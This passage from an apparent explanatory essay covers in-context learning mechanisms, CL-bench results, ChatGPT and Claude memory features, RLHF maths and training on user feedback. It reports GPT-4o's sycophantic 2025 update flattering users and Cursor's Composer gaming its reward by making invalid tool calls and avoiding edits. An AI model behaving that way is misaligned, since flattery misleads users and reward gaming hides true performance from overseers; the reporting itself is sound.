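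Suppose a text contains "Mrs Trelawney" and later "Mrs" again, and each word is one token. At the first mention, a head in an early layer copies information from "Mrs" to the next position, so the numbers for "Trelawney" also record that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate "Trelawney" and makes that word more probable as the next token. The name can be new to the model, because the head copies whatever word is at that position.

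Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together. The researchers measured in-context learning broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure includes abilities such as remembering a character's name, so it doesn't by itself explain how a model learns a task from examples. But some of the heads matched items by meaning as well as by exact wording, which is closer to what such a task requires.

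Two studies in 2023 found that a model can also condense its examples into a single internal state. For *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson gave models examples such as "France → Paris" and recorded one layer's activity, a list of numbers, at the final arrow, just before the answer. They then inserted these numbers at the same point while the model processed a new country with no examples. The model still answered with the capital, and across a range of tasks this method preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Eric Todd, Millicent Li and colleagues identified a small number of attention heads that carry information about the task and added up their average outputs. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activity could make it produce, for instance, the opposite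 of a word, even in ordinary sentences unlike the original prompts.

Most of these tasks, such as naming capitals, translating and finding opposites, would have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The vector may therefore identify a task the model can already do. That would explain how a long list of examples can fit into one short list of numbers, but it would also mean that the model is recognizing the task rather than learning it.

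Arbitrary labels are a better test, because pretraining can't have taught a model that "bar" means a bad meal. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights handle prompts with such labels. In a typical prompt, "bar" follows each complaint and "foo" follows each description of something pleasant, and the model has to label a new sentence. Attention heads, like feed-forward layers, match keys and pass on the corresponding values. Gao and Gao found that each label's position in the prompt becomes an entry in a small memory.

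About 20 heads in the middle layers store the class of the preceding sentence, such as "complaint", as a key at the label's position. The value is the label itself. At the end of the new sentence, the model works out that sentence's class, and about 90 heads in the upper layers compare it with the stored keys. They copy the labels whose keys match, which makes "bar" more probable after another complaint. About two dozen other heads reduce the probability of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise be biased towards repeating.

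To test this account, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept its label. The odds of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 18, and most of this effect came through the keys at the label positions. Substituting a different sentence of the same class hardly changed the answer, so the memory seems to pass on the sentence's class but not its wording. When they exchanged the labels instead, the answer changed through the values. This is strong evidence because the two changes affected different parts of the memory, as the account predicts.

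They also found a signal that indicates whether the prompt contains a useful pattern. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If one has, the signal makes the upper heads attend to the labels. If every label is different, those heads attend mainly to the beginning of the prompt, where there is nothing useful to copy. Attention always divides a fixed total between positions, so the heads have to attend somewhere. But a repeated label is only a rough sign that a prompt is informative, and the signal may not be essential to in-context learning. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it developed the same memory, but developed the signal only if the training penalised needless copying.

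The circuit also helps explain the experiments with flipped labels. When the labels were ordinary words such as "positive", the same types of head pushed the answer toward the pattern in the examples, while other parts of the network pushed it toward the words' usual meaning. A model's answer can therefore depend on which influence is stronger. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the heads that suppress labels increasingly counteracted the words' usual meaning as the models got better at following flipped labels.

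The circuit doesn't account for everything even in these simple prompts, since only about 60 per cent of the effect of switching a sentence's class passed through the 90 or so upper heads. The study also covered only short prompts, mostly with two labels. The models could already recognise a complaint, and the examples taught them only which label to give it. But the link between complaints and that label was new, and the models applied it correctly to sentences they hadn't seen, so they were doing more than recognising a familiar task.

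### Learning a curve from numbers

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested ordinary language models on a problem like those used in the regression studies of small transformers. They generated random curves and wrote points from them into prompts as text. Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights received up to 49 input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input.

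The researchers compared the models' errors with those of two other methods. The simpler method finds the nearest input in the examples and repeats its output. The better one, Gaussian process regression, estimates the curve from all the examples, and in this test it had the advantage of being set up for the kind of random curve used. The models' errors were well below those of the simpler method and approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew. This was also true for inputs of up to four numbers. The 14-billion-weight model did noticeably better than the smallest one, but the largest model brought no further improvement.

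Copying can't explain these results, since the right output was usually not in the prompt. The results also weaken the objection that transformers learn regression in context only when researchers train them for it. Qwen's training text must have included many tables and formulas, but each random curve was new, so the model had to estimate it from the points.

The models' predictions seemed to fit an assumption of jagged curves better than one of smooth curves. Akata and colleagues found that this was partly an artefact. The jagged assumption allows a wider range of outcomes, so even predictions from a method designed for smooth curves looked more probable under it. After a correction, the better fit to jagged curves disappeared in some cases, but the predictions still seemed to reflect an assumption that outputs change over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth curves shifted the models'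 assumptions. These assumptions therefore come from a model's weights, and they affect what it learns from a small number of examples.

### Evidence that a model represents but doesn't follow

A model can also give an answer that conflicts with correct information in its context. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied how this happens when the information is a rule about how to respond and when it is evidence that the response should be based on.

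The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the rule or the evidence, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They then ran the model on the altered prompt and added this difference to its activity. Averaged over three models, this restored the original behaviour in 98 per cent of cases for rules and 81 per cent for evidence. Adding a comparable change that contained no rule or evidence restored it in only 8 per cent of cases for rules and 34 per cent for evidence. So the model's activity can contain the supplied information in a form that later layers can use.

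Whether the information affects the reply depends on how much it contributes, through attention, to the choice of each token. Chen and colleagues calculated that these contributions must be large enough and must mostly push in the same direction, because contributions from different layers can cancel. Only some tokens are decisive: a rule often matters at those that set the reply's structure, and evidence matters at those that determine which fact the reply states. If the evidence contributes too little there, the model writes something unsupported. When the researchers increased the contribution enough, the model could switch to the supported answer.

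A wrong reply is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to take in a correction. Maria's date could be readable in the model's activity even if the most probable next token is still "1931", which the model learned in training. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief include accuracy and use, and in this case a model can meet the first without reliably meeting the second.

### CL-bench: learning from unfamiliar documents

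Most of these experiments used short prompts and answers of a word or two, but people at work often have to read a long manual or set of rules and then apply it. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this ability context learning. They reserve "in-context learning" for learning simple patterns from instructions and examples, although in both cases the context changes what the model does.

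The Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University published the benchmark in February 2026. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The experts invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real documents, or chose very specialised or recent ones, to keep models from relying on pretraining. A context and its task together average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000. The tasks include deciding legal cases, playing games with new rules, following technical procedures and inferring laws from experimental data.

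Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, for each task, and as many as 114 for a single task. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for some of the ten models tested. All of them were set to reason before answering.

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
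|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The ten models averaged 17.2 per cent. They were the leading models of early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, follows later results through the benchmark's public leaderboard. A newer model isn't always better at this task. GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor, partly because it more often broke explicit constraints and lost track of long chains of cause and effect.

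The low scores come partly from the all-or-nothing marking. *ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can follow the main reasoning correctly and still fail because it missed a few scattered requirements. If a model had a 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 17 independent rubrics, it would meet all of them only 24 per cent of the time, which is about GPT-5.1's score. Real rubrics are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a score of 24 per cent doesn't mean that a model failed to learn three-quarters of the material.

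One task involved the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user wanted to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and asked for a command to override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But the alternative it offered left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four rubrics and failed the task.

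Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in the failed answers, many of which had more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3 per cent of its failed answers, misapplied part of it in 61.5 per cent and got the format wrong in 35.3 per cent. The better models ignored less of the context than the weaker ones, but misapplied it about as often. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 of the benchmark's detailed requirements and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context, so few were impossible to infer. It also found that 12 methods for helping models use their context gave only limited gains over supplying the full text.

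The scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, and people who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with more than 90 per cent of them. That is good agreement for such complex answers, but if even one judgement in 20 is wrong, differences of a few points between models may mean little.

Without these documents, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 per cent of a sample of 1,000 tasks. This is the clearest evidence that models do learn something from them. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's successes therefore depended on the documents, although it also used general skills from training to read and apply them.

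Dou and colleagues argue that models find it harder to discover laws in data than to apply stated rules, and the last column of the table seems to support this. But that column combines different kinds of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, and only 16.8 per cent of those based on observational data. The simulations and untidy records may explain the low average as much as the need to find a rule does.

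### What a correction can achieve in one conversation

Maria's correction is much easier than most CL-bench tasks because it is one sentence with one date. But simple copying isn't quite enough. The chatbot has already written that the bridge opened in 1931, so the context contains both dates in similar positions, and an induction head that copies what followed "opened in" could copy either one. The model also has to use the fact that Maria was correcting the first date.

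If it does, the model can combine the new date with other facts in the conversation or in its weights, so the date can affect more than the next answer. Maria can also give words new meanings. If she says that "green" means a bridge is still in use and "grey" means it has closed, the experiments with arbitrary labels suggest that even a fairly small model could apply these labels to other bridges.

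We have less reason to expect a correction to give a model a skill it lacks. The examples of reversed words didn't help GPT-3, and the models in de Wynter's study often failed when new cases were unlike the examples. If Maria corrected a mistake in the chatbot's structural analysis of the bridge, the chatbot might fix that calculation but make the same mistake with the next bridge.

A model can follow a correction without being able to judge whether it is true. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the largest models followed the flipped labels even though they were wrong. Training a model to rely more on the ordinary meanings of words gives some protection against false information in the context, but it can also make the model less likely to follow a true correction that contradicts something it learned thoroughly.

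Corrections can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. All the models that Dou and colleagues examined for the effect of input length solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the input grew longer, though the longer tasks may have been harder in other ways. Everyday conversations add difficulties because people change their minds and leave out details. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion benchmark of 405 tasks based on chats, scattered notes and records of people's activities, including a category on fragmented information and revisions.

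Developers can train models to track such changes. Tencent reports that, in its internal tests of long conversations, further training of its Hy3 model reduced the rate of problems from 17.4 to 7.9 per cent. The training focused on tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to and whether a constraint from an earlier message still applies. A chatbot trained this way should be more likely to keep using 1913 when Maria returns to the first bridge after discussing the town's others.

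## What deployed chatbots keep and learn from their users

Maria's correction can outlast the conversation if a memory feature saves it for her next visit, or if the company trains a later model on it, together with the words of many other people.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, wrote short notes called saved memories during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember that the user was travelling to Singapore in July. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of how the feature developed, that these notes went out of date. In September, the list might still show the Singapore trip as upcoming. Notes could also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about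 a sprained ankle.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a process, which it calls dreaming, that runs outside any conversation. It goes through a user's past chats and selects what to keep without the user having to ask. For a year it supplemented the saved memories because it wasn't good enough to replace them.

The version that OpenAI began to release on 4 June 2026 relies on dreaming alone. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT writes a prose profile of the user under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The background process keeps the profile up to date, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Paying subscribers in the United States got the new system first. OpenAI planned to extend it to free accounts after cutting the computation they required to about a fifth of the previous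 amount.

Besides the profile, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, older saved memories, standing instructions, stored files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve the answer, rather than searching every source for every reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what they need to buy for their underwater photography setup. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera and flashes and recommends a specific trigger that fits them.

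The same model could give both answers, because the second needs only extra text in the context. OpenAI describes no change to the model's weights. The dreaming feature, like the older one, produces only text.

The background process can combine remarks from many conversations and infer things the user never stated. If Maria has asked about the bridge, the town archive and a demolished mill, the profile might describe her as interested in local history. But it might leave out the bridge's date, since memory does not retain every detail and OpenAI's published examples all concern the user's own life. ChatGPT would be more likely to retain the date if Maria asked it to.

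OpenAI tests whether the feature helps ChatGPT carry useful facts into later conversations, follow the user's preferences, and allow for the passage of time. For the first, it writes prompts that require a fact about the user and checks whether the reply uses it correctly. The Decoder reports that the success rate rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. For preferences, it rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. For questions whose right answer changes over time, it rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

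These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests itself, and about a quarter of the time-sensitive answers were still wrong. A failure could mean that ChatGPT never stored the fact, that the software didn't retrieve it, or that the model had it in the context and didn't use it. The tests also measure only how well ChatGPT uses information about its user, not whether saved experience makes a system better at a task. Researchers study that with other benchmarks, in which the system keeps notes on its own work.

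### What users can see and correct

Users could easily check the old list, delete a wrong note and be fairly sure what remained. The new profile has a summary page where users can read the main points and type corrections. ChatGPT may also show the sources of a personalised answer below it, a feature that OpenAI released with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

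OpenAI's help page warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed for a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that this matters most for inferences, because people can easily spot a false statement they once made, but a false assumption about them can influence many answers without appearing in any. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, similarly calls the summary a "lossy, assistant-mediated interpretation". Users can return to the old list of saved memories where that option is available.

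Deleting something can take several steps because ChatGPT may have more than one copy. The date Maria gave can remain in a saved memory after she deletes the chat, and it stays in the chat if she deletes only the saved memory. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove the date completely, she would have to delete it wherever it appears in her chats, saved memories, summary, files and connected services. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

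Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature. In *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic distinguishes between searching earlier conversations, which users can ask Claude to do, and memory, which carries information into new conversations. Anthropic explains in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that ordinary chats share this memory with Cowork, a product for longer tasks. If a user has told Claude in a chat how their manager likes updates written, Cowork can use this when it drafts one. Users can also view and edit a summary of what Claude remembers, or start an incognito chat that neither uses the memory nor adds to it.

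Anthropic moved its users to a new version of memory in 2026. According to the third-party site mythos.one, the old version was a summary that Claude rebuilt every 24 hours, and the new one is a set of separate entries that Claude can change during a conversation. If that is right, Anthropic did roughly the reverse of OpenAI, which replaced separate notes with a background summary. Separate entries that can be changed immediately should suit a correction like Maria's, while a background process has more material for finding patterns across months of chats.

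### How people's preferences change the weights

To change how a model behaves for all users, a company has to train it. The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one.

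Nobody could judge the millions of answers that a model produces during training, so developers use the choices to fit a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r, called the reward. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the difference a little. If the person chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows it. The reward model therefore learns to predict what people choose, regardless of why they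 choose it.

Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If this continued without restraint, the language model might drift towards strange answers that happen to score well but that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

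r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the probability the starting model gave the answer, π is the probability the model gives it now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer four times as probable and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.7.

The best solution to this trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and equally probable at the start. With β at 0.5, A becomes e², or 7.4, times as probable as B, and the model gives it 88 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.1, A becomes about 22,000 times as probable, so nearly everyone would get A even though about 27 per cent of people would have chosen B.

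Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI made RLHF famous in 2022 with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers the model wrote. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model is unlikely to have stored more facts, but it was better at doing what people asked, which is the kind of improvement RLHF is good at producing.

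Paid raters can follow written guidelines and take time to check an answer, but they are judging answers to other people's requests. Users know what they wanted, and products can ask them to rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because these ratings don't compare two answers, developers need a different formula, such as one that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. Companies can also infer approval from what users do next, for example whether a programmer keeps the code that a model wrote. OpenAI combines many such signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

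### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI published that list after releasing an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the flattery. The memory feature also seemed to add to it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

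A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can lead a chatbot to flatter its users. Suppose a frank answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.3 from the ratings reward, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for half as much as the main reward, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. This can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is good, and without most users preferring it in every case.

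Testing before the release had not stopped the sycophantic update. It did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to check for sycophancy, because users may like a model for being sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

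Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT puts in the model's context, which immediately reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to delay them.

The episode is strong evidence that users' reactions can quickly change a model for everyone. It also shows that the change can have little to do with knowledge. Praise for a reply that supported a bad plan taught the model something about the user's mood, whether or not the reply was true.

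### Learning from what users write

Users' messages contain far more information than their ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of these messages, 26.5 per cent tried a request again with some feedback, while 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, the share with feedback was 83 per cent. This category includes messages that add a missing detail or ask for a longer answer, so the share that correct a factual error must be smaller.

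Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took answers that had dissatisfied users and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements. For one set it was given the user's complaint, and for the other only the original request. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each set. The table gives the results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

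| Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench score | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Trained on answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Trained on answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the hard ones. The pattern was stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, which scored 51.7 on WildBench without the complaints and 31.8 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which makes its answers worse when a request is already clear and detailed.

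They also found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Simply rewarding whatever pleased the user would reinforce this compliance.

Jin and colleagues got better results by discarding much of the data. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its own unsatisfactory answers based on users' feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions to the old. When they used all the rewrites, its scores rose by only about 3 points on two kinds of evaluation. When they first used a reward model to remove rewrites that scored worse than the original, along with other poor examples, its scores rose by more than 22 points on one and nearly 18 on the other. In a small study, human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6 per cent of the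 time. Training on conversations with 1,268 people also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10 people.

But users often want different things. In a sample of WildChat users, half preferred full, informative answers and 36 per cent preferred concise ones. Jin and colleagues therefore summarised each user's preferences briefly and included the summary in the prompt during training. Including it again when the model answered raised the model's personalisation score from 54.6 to 62.5 per cent, though it followed instructions slightly less well. The model had learned in training how to adapt to descriptions of users, while the facts about each user stayed in the prompt, much as they do with ChatGPT's memory.

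In another experiment, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in wrong solutions to mathematics problems without correcting it. After training on rewrites based on 10,000 such solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Feedback on particular errors can thus improve performance on new problems, at least when the feedback is reliable and plentiful.

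Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the earlier doubts arose partly from how researchers judged the results. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time with feedback and 70 per cent without it, while a smaller model did so 53 and 26 per cent of the time. They then gave an AI judge pairs of answers in which only the one based on feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that answer in just 34 per cent of the larger model's pairs and 54 per cent of the smaller one's. If one model can't find a fault without help, another may also fail to notice when it has been corrected.

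Results from Liu and colleagues partly support this. Using another set of conversations, they had a reward model compare new answers written with and without the complaint. It rated those written with the complaint higher only 19 per cent of the time when given just the original request, but 48 per cent of the time when also given the complaint. Even then, the complaint brought no clear advantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but did not train a model on them, so they haven't shown that the losses on WildBench were not real. Their automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed also agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations, though it agreed well on a set with deliberately inserted errors.

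Feedback from one user may not suit others, which also makes it harder to teach one model from many users. Another model classified only 47.9 per cent of the feedback in the study as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a company shouldn't conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid separate rewrites and reward models by using in-context learning to produce the training signal. The model first gives each token of its earlier answer a probability in the normal way. It then does so again with the user's next message in its context. For each token, the signal is

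A = ln[p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation)].

If the model gave "1931" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.1 after reading Maria's correction, A is ln(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes "1931" less probable. Tokens that the correction doesn't affect have A values near zero, so their probabilities hardly change. Training therefore turns the temporary effect of a message into a lasting change to the weights. Because each token has its own value, the method addresses a weakness of ratings, which apply to a whole answer even if only one word was wrong.

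The method brought modest gains using about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.5 to 63.3. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These averages don't measure whether the models retained any particular correction. The method can also update the model after each message, which makes it more like attempts to make models learn from single experiences.

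### Retraining every few hours

Developers don't have to wait months between releases. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains some of its models on users' behaviour several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program as someone types, and the programmer can accept it with one key. In September 2025, when the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company used the resulting data.

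In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the suggestion's chance of success, is above 25 per cent, so the model should learn to make a suggestion in those cases and otherwise show nothing. The method needs data from the current model, because reactions to an older one would concern suggestions that the current model might no longer make. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their reactions for the next round of training. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

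The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per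 cent.

Composer also learned to exploit faults in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the reward; otherwise the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. As with GPT-4o, the training worked as designed, but the reward didn't quite measure what the company wanted.

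These are the fastest cycles of this kind with published details, and they show that the delay doesn't have to be months. But even Cursor's models don't learn from one person at a time. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data, so one programmer's rejection has almost no effect.

### Whose conversations companies may use

Whether a company can train a later model on Maria's conversation depends on the product, her settings and the company's rules. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business accounts or from developers using its programming interface. It also doesn't train on temporary chats, unless the user saves one, which makes it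 an ordinary chat. The opt-out setting covers the memory feature, so OpenAI may train on remembered information about a user who hasn't opted out.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* required people with personal accounts to choose whether their new and resumed chats could help train Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarizes its July 2026 privacy policy, confirms that users still control whether their chats are used for training. Anthropic doesn't train on data from its commercial products by default.

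Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes two exceptions. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company receives the entire conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and use for training after separating it from the user's identity. It may also use conversations flagged by its safety systems to train the models that detect misuse.

These rules allow companies to train on conversations but don't require it. A company may filter out a conversation or never select it. Users don't find out which of their messages had an effect, and they can't easily take one back. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that if someone withdraws permission, the company stops using their chats in future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in training that has already begun.

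### What happens to a true correction

Suppose Maria has allowed training and the company selects her conversation. A paid rater in another country who compares an answer that gives 1931 with one that gives 1913 may find them equally good, and might choose the one with the clearer layout. The preference formula gives the same reward to two dates that people can't tell apart, so training doesn't favour either. If the rater checks the web and most pages give 1931, the mistaken date, the rater will choose the answer that gives it.

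Maria's own message is better evidence, but a filter that uses another model might reject an answer with 1913 because that model had also learned 1931. If the company accepted every such correction, it would also train on the prankster's claim that the date is 1319. To learn reliably from one person, a developer would need some way to check who is right, such as a photograph of the carved date.

Maria, by contrast, learned the date from a single look at the parapet. She also remembers how she learned it, so she can revise it for a good reason. If she finds in the archive that the masons laid the foundation stone in 1913, she will understand why the carving misled her. Training on approval changes a model's probabilities but usually leaves the model with no record of which user or evidence changed them. A saved note is closer to Maria's learning in this respect, because it can contain the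 date, its source and a later revision.

Pooled feedback is better suited to things that no single user could teach. Cursor's model used hundreds of millions of reactions to learn when to show nothing, though each programmer who ignored a bad suggestion gave it very little information. Ratings from many people can also teach a chatbot to answer the question first or to explain its reasoning clearly. Facts about a small town's bridge rarely come up often enough for this to work. If Maria wants her neighbour to get the right date, she would probably do better to correct the town's Wikipedia article, which a chatbot can find in a web search and a later model may be pretrained on.

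## Tests of whether models improve with experience

Suppose Maria asks an AI agent (a model that works through a task step by step with software tools) to catalogue the town archive. In the first few boxes, it has to discover that one clerk wrote the month before the day and that two series of papers share the same shelf marks. A human assistant would catalogue the hundredth box faster than the first and with fewer mistakes. We can't tell whether an agent would too from the fact that it has memory features or was trained on users' ratings.

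Ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether a model improves with experience. They start each question with an empty context, so nothing from one question can help the model with the next. When scores rise from year to year, it is usually because newer models took the test. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported in October 2026 that frontier models won more than 90 per cent of games of this card-based video game at its easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at its hardest, though months earlier frontier models could barely win at all. That is fast progress from one model to another, but it doesn't show whether any of them plays its tenth game better than its first.

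To test whether a model learns from experience, researchers need to run it on the same series of related problems twice, once with its history and once without. Good results with the history do not show learning on their own, because the later problems may be easier, a strong model may do well throughout without learning anything, and an agent that makes many attempts will sometimes succeed by luck.

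### Gain

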